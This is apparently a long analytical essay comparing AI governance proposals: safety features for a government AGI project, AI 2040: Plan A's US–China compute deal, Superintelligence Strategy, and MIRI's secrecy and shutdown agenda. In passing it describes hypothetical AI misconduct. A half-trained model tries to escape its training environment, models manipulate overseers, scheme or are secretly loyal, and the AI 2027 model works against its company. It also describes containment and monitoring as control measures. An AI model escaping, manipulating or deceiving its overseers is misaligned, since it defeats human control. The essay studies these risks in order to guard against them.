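| Feature | What the project would do |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Get news of dangerous capabilities to the people in charge quickly, and protect staff who raise concerns |
| Pause protocols | Decide in advance which risks stop development, and let staff at every level call a halt |
| Board oversight | Put major technical decisions to a civilian board of experts with binding powers from Congress |
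| Audit and risk monitoring | Have one team examine the safety work and another estimate the probability of a catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals' real progress and plan for crises such as stolen models, a threat of war or a coup inside the project |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement on AI, such as controls built into chips |
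| Automated research plan | Limit the authority of AI systems that do research, and how much they may speed it up |

### How a warning would travel

The people working directly with a model will probably be the first to see it do something dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse wants them to report regularly, perhaps every quarter. They would also report when effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) grows, and when a model shows any ability on a list that the project has drawn up in advance.

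She notes that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled, while Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one. A project that increased its effective compute a hundredfold would file six reports under OpenAI's rule, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's.

Each report would go to the Board, chosen officials in the executive branch, the internal auditors and the risk monitoring team, which would make it hard for any one manager to hide bad news. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a system modelled on CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the President to urgent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The National Security Agency could run the AI version, and the project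 could hold drills.

An ability should trigger a report well before it is dangerous enough to trigger a pause, so that leaders have time to act. But nobody has yet worked out a good list of abilities or reliable tests for all of them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to make this research an early priority and set very cautious thresholds in the meantime.

Some worries won't match anything on a list, such as when an engineer thinks that colleagues might be cutting corners. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel for dissent like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the complaint. The engineer could stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case, and could appeal.

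### Who could stop a training run

Suppose a junior engineer sees a half-trained model trying to break out of its training environment. The engineer contacts a designated senior colleague, who halts the run without asking anyone else. That colleague does not interact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. Within an hour, the engineer sends a justification to the auditors and risk monitors. If they find the threat credible, the Board and a senior official learn of it within the next several hours. The Board then decides whether training can resume.

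The President could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis, but would have to go through the same colleague. The data centre would have no outside connection, so a remote switch couldn't work.

Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. A spy or saboteur could also call a pause, so she requires senior approval for longer ones. She points out that letting staff only request a pause, as a more cautious employer might, is safe only if dangers develop slowly enough for someone to review the request.

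She doesn't rely only on staff noticing trouble. The project would also stop at fixed checkpoints:

- before the main phase of training
- after that phase, but before further training
- before staff use the model for their own research
- before the model gets access to new systems, data or computing power

At each checkpoint the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe in a particular setting. A supermajority of the Board would have to approve it. If the team couldn't make the case, the project would wait, even if nobody had seen the model do anything wrong.

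Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that researchers can't yet make a full safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025. She concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary, and that following her protocols would delay AGI until the science improves. She thinks the project should accept this delay.

So a government that followed all her advice would not get the programme dedicated to racing that the Commission asked for. Her report is neutral about whether the government should start a project, but not about how fast the project should go. Someone who read only the abstract and executive summary would miss both points, because the report states its neutrality at the end of the introduction and warns about delay much later.

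### A recommendation its author doesn't want followed

*Honorable AI*, by the LessWrong writer Kaarel, includes a disclaimer directly beside its advice. It proposes making a human-level AI that keeps its promises even in extreme situations. Its makers would let it become as capable as it could if it promised to spend 1,000 years destroying every attempt to build AGI, otherwise interfere with human life as little as possible, and then take half the universe and leave humanity the other half. This would be a pivotal act in MIRI's sense, and its success would depend on whether the AI kept its word.

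Kaarel was tempted to call this plan "my top recommendation for an AI manhattan project", but declined to recommend starting one. Kaarel expected such a project either to race towards an AGI that would disempower humanity or to do no significant work. If a very competent one existed anyway, Kaarel would want its best people to come up with better plans of their own. Kaarel also thought banning AGI for a very long time was a better plan than this one.

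Kaarel was mainly using the plan to argue that people could solve alignment given enough time, perhaps 500 years of concentrated effort. A plan can support that argument even if no government should try it. A commenter, TsviBT, doubted that an AI would or should keep such a promise. One of Kaarel's ideas for finding an honourable AI was to simulate the evolution of AI societies and study their members. TsviBT thought this would be much harder than building AGI, and Kaarel agreed. A project in a hurry would therefore have little use for the recommendation, though it could still quote the words "top recommendation".

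### The case against the project itself

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States should not start a government AGI project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplied AI developers with training data. They describe a compound in the American desert where the government has gathered the country's AI chips and top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. They expect that China could see the compound by satellite and would respond before the project finished.

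China would have a reason to sabotage an American AGI project, because its survival would be at risk if the project lost control of its AI, and the United States might be able to dominate it permanently if the project kept control. China could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt the training data, launch a cyberattack on the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Burying the data centre would add years to its construction and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They expect that an American project would typically lead to extreme escalation, and the worst outcome they foresee is human extinction.

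Most of the features Hastings-Woodhouse proposes don't address this argument. Better reporting and stricter checkpoints make the project less likely to lose control of its AI, but they don't reassure a rival who fears that the project will succeed. Her geopolitics division and her plan for the end state do address that fear, but both depend on China believing American promises about how an overwhelming advantage would be used. She herself doubts that a satisfactory end state is possible.

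However, the argument from sabotage applies to any American effort that seems close to superintelligence, including a private one. Hendrycks and colleagues write that corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". They therefore object mainly to a government or company seeking a monopoly on superintelligence, and their argument doesn't show that leaving the work to companies would be safer.

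They also advise on how to limit the damage from states threatening each other's AI projects, which they think will happen anyway. They want states to prepare better cyberattacks on rival projects, so that states won't need to use missiles, and to build data centres far from cities. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly tries to limit the damage from a government AGI project that she assumes has already started.

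### Advising a project one may oppose

Critics of such advice can object that a list of safety features makes a dangerous project look responsible and so easier to approve. Hastings-Woodhouse gives a historical example. In 1945 a panel of four physicists advised the Interim Committee, which was advising the President on nuclear energy. She writes that officials set up the panel partly to appease scientists who worried about using the bomb first and about an arms race with the Soviet Union. The four were not full members of the committee, and their advice was not binding. Many Manhattan Project scientists disagreed with the panel's view on using the bomb against Japan.

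She concludes that the experts on an AGI board need full membership and binding powers. But a government in a hurry might prefer the 1945 arrangement, which offers reassurance without slowing anything down. She also suggests that METR and Redwood, neither of which builds AGI, could provide expertise to the board. If their staff joined, they would share responsibility for a project they might have opposed.

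The reply is that a project begun without advice would be worse, and some of the advice takes years to carry out. Harris and Harris think it would take years to replace the Chinese-made components in American data centres. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that it would take about 18 months just to develop convincing prototypes of chips that can enforce an international agreement. Congress would also have to pass a law to give the Board its powers. If nobody prepares these things before a crisis, the project will probably start without them.

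Whether publishing safety advice for a government AGI project does more good than harm depends partly on how likely the project is without it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the advice raises the chance of the project from 20% to 22%. If the project is worse than no project, the advice reduces expected harm only if it makes the project more than about 9% (2/22) less harmful. If the advice instead raised the chance from 2% to 4%, it would have to make the project more than 50% less harmful. So advice is easiest to justify when officials are already seriously considering a project. Someone who thinks a government project would be safer than a race between companies has no reason to count the higher chance as a harm.

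In 2024 and 2025, most of the pressure for a project came from sources other than safety advice. Axios (2025) described a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China and little interest in regulating AI. Hastings-Woodhouse's fellowship report, with its checklist of pauses, is unlikely to have added much to that pressure, so in this case the reply seems stronger than the objection.

The more serious risk is that officials will choose only the features they like. They might accept the auditors and the emergency messages but refuse to let the Board stop a training run. The project would then seem much safer even though the risk had fallen only slightly. Hastings-Woodhouse makes it easier to pick and choose by concluding that "some or all" of the features could reduce the risk, without saying which ones a project must have before it starts.

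Some of the advice would be useful even if the government never started an AGI project. Harris and Harris report that simple additions to a data centre could block the cheapest attacks, and the same additions would protect a private company. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to put the verification project in a national laboratory, outside the AGI project and with lighter security, so that other countries could help. The verification methods could also support an international agreement to stop development.

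## AI 2040: Plan A, a recommendation to governments

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026, recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Checking that other countries are keeping the agreement is central to the plan, and Hastings-Woodhouse wanted a national laboratory to work out how such checks could be done. The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It was already well known for a forecast that made no recommendations.

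### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, from April 2025, is a month-by-month account of a race to build superintelligence. The story splits near the end, when staff at the leading American company find evidence that their newest model is working against them and the company must decide whether to carry on. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it withdraws the model, brings in outside researchers and trains safer systems whose reasoning people can follow. The US government gives the company its American competitors' computing power, so it can do this without losing its lead over China. Humanity survives, but a small committee of officials and executives controls the superintelligence.

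The slowdown ending of AI 2027, in which people survive, was a best guess at how they might muddle through, not a recommendation. AI 2027 said that it did not endorse many of the actions in that ending and that the ending relied on optimistic assumptions about alignment.

People in Washington argued about the forecast and insiders at AI companies picked it apart, according to the Hungarian site Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). Vice President JD Vance read it. The slowdown ending made less of an impression than the warning, at least in the press a year later. Qubit called both endings grim, while a Semafor columnist summed up the whole forecast as one in which humanity doesn't make it. Neither mistook the slowdown for a proposal, as the authors had intended, but the authors had not yet recommended a course of action.

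### How the deal would work

AI 2040: Plan A turns to governments because it does not expect a company to solve the problem by slowing down on its own. Kokotajlo once asked an audience of about a hundred people, some 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its own AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. Qubit reports that the typical answers were three months and a third of the lead. That would be a one-month slowdown, which is less than Greenblatt allowed even under his Plan C.

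| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China agree not to race to superintelligence |
| 2030 | Monitoring is ready, just as companies would otherwise have fully automated AI research |
| Early 2030s | Companies train more capable models under a shared limit, which rises over time |
| About 2035 | Both countries stop at the level of top human experts |
| 2040 | People hand some powers to aligned AI, and superintelligence follows |

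The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and wrote some of Plan A, explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. A run of alarming AI incidents convinces Washington that events are out of its control, but it fears that China will overtake the US if the US slows down alone. China has similar worries about AI and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if each side cheats as much as it can.

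New chips are easier to control than existing ones because only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The two governments would tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide easily, and sales records would lead inspectors to many of the others. AI 2040 estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips this way.

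The chips would then go to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors could inspect what the other was doing. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, put the cost of the first hardware at a few billion dollars, with perhaps 0.1% to 1% added to the cost of each new data centre. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others watched, and there would be no world regulator.

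After a temporary halt, existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would resume training models under a ceiling on capability. The two governments would raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. Companies would have to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, but not the weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. Plan A calls this total research transparency. Dozens of companies could then catch up with the leaders, so no single company would control the world's only advanced AI.

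Plan A recommends that most progress come from adding chips, because governments can count and destroy chips but not ideas. The world would then have far more chips after a few years, and Kokotajlo expects that if the deal collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power. Plan A therefore recommends that countries build new data centres where their rivals could destroy them if the deal broke down, such as in Mongolia. It calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Hendrycks complained on LessWrong that the idea closely resembled his Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and that he wasn't cited even though he had pointed this out before publication. The authors called the omission an oversight and promised a footnote.

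Around 2035, both governments stop raising the limit on AI capabilities. By then AI systems match the best human experts, are faster and cheaper, and can run in enormous numbers. Much of their work is on alignment. They are kept in guarded data centres with little connection to the outside, where people and other companies' AI systems watch them. Plan A does not expect such measures to hold a superintelligence, so the pause has to come before anyone builds one.

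Life outside the data centres would still change quickly despite the pause. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037. A "citizen's dividend" supports everyone else, rising from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

Once researchers are very sure the AI systems are aligned, governments give the systems the final say over things like nuclear weapons, so that no leader can launch a coup or a war. People still decide everyday policy. The scenario moves to superintelligence soon afterwards, but Alexander writes that this is only for the sake of the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the aligned AI systems say they need that long.

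### The missing 1.5%

Suppose China signs the deal, hides all the chips that inspectors can't trace, and uses them to train the most powerful military AI it can. The pause is safe only while this secret project remains behind.

One of the authors wrote on LessWrong that the secret project in the scenario has chips equivalent to about 500,000 Nvidia H100s, while the world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them doing AI research. The project therefore has about one two-hundredth of the computing power that the world was using for AI research when the deal began.

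"AI 2040: Plan A" estimates that the secret project would need only somewhat more than a decade to threaten the other side, although one year of the world's work would take it 200 years if progress were proportional to computing power. Part of the difference is presumably that extra chips bring diminishing returns. The hidden researchers can also read whatever the open projects publish. A commenter calculated that a Chinese secret project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, and asked why it should take so long when the open projects had been only a year away in 2030. The author answered that the secret project had very few chips, and that limiting its access to better algorithms was a main reason for making progress through chips instead.

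This gives the two governments a deadline. If they kept AI at the level of human experts for twenty years, someone who cheated might get to superintelligence first. Tracing more chips would give the governments more time, and publishing better algorithms would leave them less.

Astral Codex Ten describes two more reasons to hurry. Arms control agreements tend to fall apart. The last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and the deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once somebody can train a dangerous model on a university's computers, inspectors are unlikely to find it.

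Yet Rodriguez and Cox write that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. That is consistent with the deadline only if inspectors find the secret project in the meantime. The authors think inspectors very probably would, and that by 2040 new lie detectors and monitoring methods would remove most of the doubt. But in another reply, one of them put the chance of lie detectors arriving during such a pause at only two in three, and said the plan didn't depend on them. If so, a long pause relies mainly on ordinary spying and inspection.

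"AI 2040: Plan A" gives a secret project less than a 10% chance of success and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog disagreed, arguing that China could sign the deal to slow the US down and run a secret project as a bonus. This is a good reason to doubt that low odds would deter anyone. But if China were caught, it could lose the deal, and with it the enforced tie that made signing attractive.

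### Why they published it, and what it cost

Kokotajlo gave Alexander several reasons for releasing such an ambitious plan. Alexander best remembered the argument that it should set a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes a job retraining programme or a ban on data centres, voters can ask where the proposal leads and whether that is as good as Plan A. Bensinger had hoped that developers would compete to have the sanest plan, and a minimum standard could bring politicians into the same competition.

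The AI Futures Project also wrote "AI 2040: Plan A" to test its own policies. It argues that most AI policy proposals look worse once someone tries to write a detailed and plausible story in which they succeed. Few people do this to their favourite policy, because they might find something wrong with it. The AI Futures Project compares the exercise to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though nobody expects events to follow them.

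They were also preparing for a crisis. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes the future. Kokotajlo expects an American president to panic about AI at some point and hopes that people will already be discussing ideas like Plan A by then, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian report that draws on his interview with the Washington Post.

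This argument can hold even if Plan A is unlikely, but it requires somebody to have done the slow work beforehand. A president who panics can adopt an idea in a day, but monitoring equipment takes a year or two to develop. The authors maintain a page for people who want to help with verification, and Alexander has recommended grants to organisations that are building the equipment. These efforts may do as much as the scenario to prepare for a crisis.

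Plan A took up most of the AI Futures Project's staff time for a year, according to the organisation. If the five authors other than Greenblatt, who works at Redwood, each spent more than half of that year on it, together they put in more than two and a half years of work. This estimate excludes the time spent by Greenblatt, Alexander and Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, several of whose staff worked on the scenario for months. It also doesn't account for the other work the team could have done. When a reader asked about the team's next forecast of AI timelines, one author replied that it was a fairly high priority but that nothing was ready.

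### A recommendation that contains predictions

*AI 2040: Plan A* describes itself as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It recommends that governments carry out the plan but doesn't expect them to. It also predicts what would happen if they did, including growth rates and job losses. Readers can therefore support the policy but dispute the forecast.

Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does happen. The chance that governments adopt such a plan and the world avoids total catastrophe is therefore between about 4% (0.05 × 0.85) and 17% (0.20 × 0.85) on these figures.

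Most readers understood what kind of document Plan A was. Axios' *First look* called it a proposal and a prescription. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, described it as a stress test of the claim that AI governance needs a treaty on computing power. Qubit called it a strategic scenario, not a prophecy. Semafor's columnist wrote that the group was advocating a pause, and wondered whether its optimism would be a better sales pitch than fear. Kokotajlo replied that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped "more savvy people" would turn it into a more compelling plan.

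But some judged it by how likely it was. The same columnist compared it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. The German site F-News correctly described AI 2040 as a recommendation, but then found it unconvincing as a forecast because too many conditions had to hold at once. A LessWrong reader thought it resembled science fiction in which the writer delays the AI takeover to leave room for human-scale plot twists. This reaction is understandable because Plan A is written as a story with dates, and its title resembles that of AI 2027, which was a forecast.

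The economic predictions are open to criticism. One blog reader called them laughable and told the authors to talk to people who design robots and build factories. On LessWrong, an author argued that if AI companies are close to automating their own research, they are probably also close to having robots that can build power plants. Somebody with experience of industrial sites disagreed, arguing that permits, raw materials and the variety of problems in a factory would hold robots back for years. The author's claim is a guess about two very different kinds of work. The plan's pleasant middle years depend on it, though the case for a pause does not.

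None of these readers thought the AI Futures Project intended to build AGI or was promising anything. Unlike MIRI's Arbital articles, "AI 2040: Plan A" named the governments it called on to act.

### Good decisions for ten years

In the scenario, the United States makes only good choices, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when cheating helps it. Astral Codex Ten says so openly. Part of this is harmless, because anyone who recommends something has to imagine the recipient doing it. But Plan A also depends on the recipient doing it well for a decade, which is harder to accept.

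One LessWrong critic imagined how regulators might try to slow algorithmic progress. An Indian company publishes a paper too vague for anyone to reproduce, and its model seems slightly smarter afterwards. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined out of concern that an ocean data centre would harm fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the technique, so everyone drops the matter. Months later a test suggests that models using the technique are more inclined to scheme, and the President has to find time to threaten other leaders over a score that few people understand. The critic doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two this way.

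"AI 2040: Plan A" expresses hope that AI forecasters and advisers will help voters and politicians choose better. They might, but most of that help would arrive in the 2030s, after the United States had made its hardest decision.

In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, an admiring reader wrote that "AI 2040: Plan A" left its political assumptions unstated. The reader said politicians would have to accept by 2028 that AI and competition with China were a single problem, though most see them as separate. An election about AI would also favour the simplest answer, which might be for the government to take over the AI companies. This also weakens the argument from crisis readiness, since a frightened president may prefer a cruder plan that is easier to explain.

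The US government did not seem close to adopting any such deal that September. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz reported almost no substantive response in Washington to that summer's AI incidents and calls for a slowdown. When asked whether he was concerned about AI causing human extinction, President Trump said he was not, and that his concern was losing to China.

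Kokotajlo had expected something like this. He told Axios that it was worth recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. By late July he had also changed the order of the steps. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he now thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expected slower American progress to slow China too, because much of China's progress builds on it. The new order would require less diplomacy but even more action from Congress and the President.

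China's leaders may also be harder to persuade than Plan A suggests. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that it separates the interests of the President, Congress and AI companies but treats China as a single actor. A deal that made ordinary Chinese people rich could weaken the few leaders who would have to sign it. Someone replied that without a deal, those leaders would lose the race to the United States, and perhaps their power or their lives.

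### Publishing the research

Yudkowsky's checklist required an AGI project to keep its discoveries inside a trusted group, whereas Plan A would make every project publish them. They differ because Yudkowsky thought a rival with the key ideas could soon build an unaligned AGI, while Plan A argues that a rival would also need an enormous number of chips, which the two governments would control.

Controlling chips will not be enough if somebody finds a way to build advanced AI on modest hardware. One LessWrong commenter thought researchers would probably find one, and wanted governments to restrict the sharing of advanced AI research. Only people with security clearances would see it, and American and Chinese officials would sit in each other's laboratories. The commenter mainly wanted to slow progress, since fields advance fastest when researchers share their discoveries freely.

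An author replied that Plan A does include serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress, since companies have less reason to look for a better method if they must hand it to their competitors. The author added that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter rules if governments were willing and could limit the harm. Another participant asked how the commenter's own deal would survive a very efficient method, since both governments would know it and could use it in secret. The commenter conceded that this would still be very bad news, and put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95%.

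So secrecy might postpone that discovery, but it wouldn't save the deal from it. Transparency may not slow research much either, because researchers like to publish. When an interviewer raised this with Romeo Dean, one of the authors, he agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

Ajeya Cotra, who invented Magma, made the best case for publishing the research. She now works at METR, and in Planned Obsolescence she described investigating the risk of losing control of AI at four leading companies. METR had to justify each question in advance by showing how it related to misalignment, so it could ask about dangers it had already thought of but could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss them. A friend of hers compared it to checking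 a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

With total research transparency, outside scientists could look for problems that nobody had thought to ask about. Enforcing a rule would mostly mean checking whether a company was following it, and researchers at competing companies would have the knowledge and incentive to report violations. Outsiders would also be more likely to notice if a company had trained a model to be secretly loyal to it.

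Cotra doesn't expect to get all this. Companies would lose extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects a weaker system based on outside auditors, some of them working inside the companies, which she says could support "Plan A- or B+ or whatever you want to call it". She warns that anything less than full transparency makes it harder to know whether people can trust the systems. She was using Plan A much as Kokotajlo had hoped, as a standard for judging the more modest plan that might really happen.

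### Plan S and a longer halt

Some readers thought Plan A went too far. One blog reader found the prospect of American and Chinese officials monitoring all computing power at least as frightening as superintelligence. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that a slowdown would delay useful inventions for no reason. Alexander answers that Plan A still allows faster growth than most AI enthusiasts expect. He accepts that if powerful AI is not close, he is wrong about everything.

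On LessWrong, more of the criticism came from people who wanted to stop AI development for longer. "AI 2040: Plan A" compares its proposal with four alternatives, Plans B, C, D and S. Under Plan S, governments shut AI development down, and its supporters hope to gain 25 years or more. The paper's main objection to Plan S is that the shutdown agreement would probably break down eventually and the race would begin again.

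The critic who imagined the Indian company answered that governments could destroy many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip the factories. Rebuilding everything might take 10 to 20 years, which would give countries time to revive a broken agreement. Someone else noticed that chip research and production could continue under AI 2040's version of Plan S. The race might then restart with far more computing power, and the long halt could do more harm than good.

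One author thought that dismantling the chip industry was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A". The worry about dismantling it was again that someone would run a secret project. Owning 100,000 hidden chips gives little advantage in a world full of AI, but could be decisive if nobody else has any. The critic replied that governments frightened enough to blow up their own factories would be unlikely to start such a project, and that spies would probably find it and bombers destroy it. The critic also expected most of the hidden chips to wear out in about five years.

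The choice depends largely on what people would do with the extra decades. The critic hoped that in another century the great powers might become as friendly as France and Germany are now. Others wanted to use the time to raise human intelligence, as Wei Dai had suggested in his argument about MIRI, and asked why Plan S didn't mention it. An author answered that more intelligent people might build superintelligence faster, since many of those racing to build it today are very clever. The author had also been reluctant to alarm readers by raising the subject without a strong reason.

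The AI Futures Project introduced Plan A as "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the discussion that followed, one author told a supporter of a complete ban that Plan S was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A.

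## Organisations that publish plans for stopping, or keep their plans private

Since 2023, MIRI has sought something close to the shutdown that the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. Before that, it spent several years telling outsiders very little about its main research. MIRI has therefore tried both keeping quiet and publishing a plan for not building AGI, instead of publishing a plan for building it.

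### Research behind closed doors

The secrecy that MIRI announced in November 2018 applied more to research results than to strategy. MIRI still told the public roughly what it was aiming for, and staff could still choose to release a finding, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares and his colleagues outlined the new research. They wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that trains nearly all modern AI, and they wanted the resulting systems to be ones people could understand and align from the start. They were also running software experiments on some of the deeper alignment problems. They said that MIRI wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell, but gave no technical details.

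Soares called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", which meant getting to where people could think about alignment "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He worried that an idea that made AI easier to align might also make it more powerful, and that nobody could tell in advance. He gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower limit for each answer, which keeps errors under control but doesn't make a computer any faster, so publishing something like it would be harmless. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. A discovery about alignment could turn out like either one, and it might take years to find out which.

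He accepted that this danger was smaller if AGI was close, because a new theory would have little time to influence anyone. But MIRI's researchers disagreed about how close it was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI arrived soon.

The policy was also meant to help MIRI's researchers think. Some had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet considered. They reported that their discussions ranged more widely at MIRI retreats where everyone agreed to keep what was said private. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and judge its dangers later. Soares thought the early results were too muddled to be of much use to others. He compared them to the physicist Michael Faraday's laboratory notes, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.

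The one kind of reader MIRI had in mind for unfinished work was a project committed to the common good, with an adequate security mindset and a strong interest in deconfusion. The first two conditions resemble dimensions of Yudkowsky's checklist. MIRI had not released the checklist in 2018, so a developer who wanted to qualify could not have looked up the standard.

### What the secrecy cost

Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get useful criticism, work with outsiders and raise money. He planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment but thought MIRI would probably bear most of the other difficulties in full.

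The large funders kept giving, at least at first. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year, against total spending of slightly over $7.4 million, and MIRI felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser. But a large funder can ask questions in private, which small donors generally can't do. When MIRI raised money from the public in 2025, a reader on the EA Forum asked what its recent projects were and what each had cost, and argued that withholding most of its work was a poor way to appeal to the public. A MIRI employee replied that people overestimated how much was secret for safety reasons, and that MIRI mainly wanted donors who would support unusual bets without a detailed justification for each.

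The loss of outside criticism may have mattered more, though it is harder to measure. By the end of 2020, Soares thought the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether MIRI had done it badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved to new experiments.

Other researchers would have liked to know which explanation was right. If the theory was wrong, they should avoid it, but if MIRI had only applied it badly, somebody else could try again. Without the details, they couldn't help MIRI find out or learn much from the failure. Still, publishing might not have produced much good criticism. Soares had complained that even people who read MIRI's public papers often deeply misunderstood why it was doing the research.

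The failure also doesn't show whether releasing the theory would have been dangerous. A theory can fail to solve alignment and still contain a trick that makes AI more capable, so MIRI may have been right to keep it private.

Speaking personally, the MIRI employee who answered the EA Forum reader in 2025 considered MIRI's Agent Foundations work a clear success because other researchers had built on its ideas. MIRI had published much of that work. The employee thought a large research push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". The push was kept private, but it was also more speculative, so secrecy may not have caused its failure. Still, private research benefits outsiders only if it succeeds, because they can't learn to avoid a failure that was never published.

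### From alignment research to a halt

At the start of 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and had found the public more willing to listen than it expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs had been the magazine's most visited page for a week. Bourgon still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to work.

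MIRI's new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until humanity understood such systems far better and could keep them out of careless hands. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them to create an "off switch", meaning the laws and equipment needed to shut down AI development later.

Lisa Thiergart, at MIRI, disagreed. She thought the organisation was better suited to research in the longer term, and could achieve more by persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus than by hoping for strong regulation within three years. A commenter on LessWrong said that if alignment seemed to make progress over the next few years, whether or not the progress was real, MIRI could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings.

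In May 2024, MIRI published its communications strategy for convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI rejected advice to ask for something more moderate. Its communications manager wrote that many people at other organisations agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a watered-down message.

### The draft agreement

MIRI then drafted the agreement it wanted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

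The main limit is on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which could not exceed 10²⁴. Anyone who wanted to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and would have to accept monitoring, while smaller training runs would be unrestricted. By the paper's estimates, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models like it.

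To enforce the limit, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues want them to do this by combining sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers, intelligence work and short-notice inspections. Under their proposal, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip manages about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 could reach 10²² operations, and so break the rule on approval, in about a week. It would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations and train a prohibited model.

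The agreement would also ban some AI research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in just over four years, and anybody could then train it without approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may alone have been worth nearly two years of ordinary progress.

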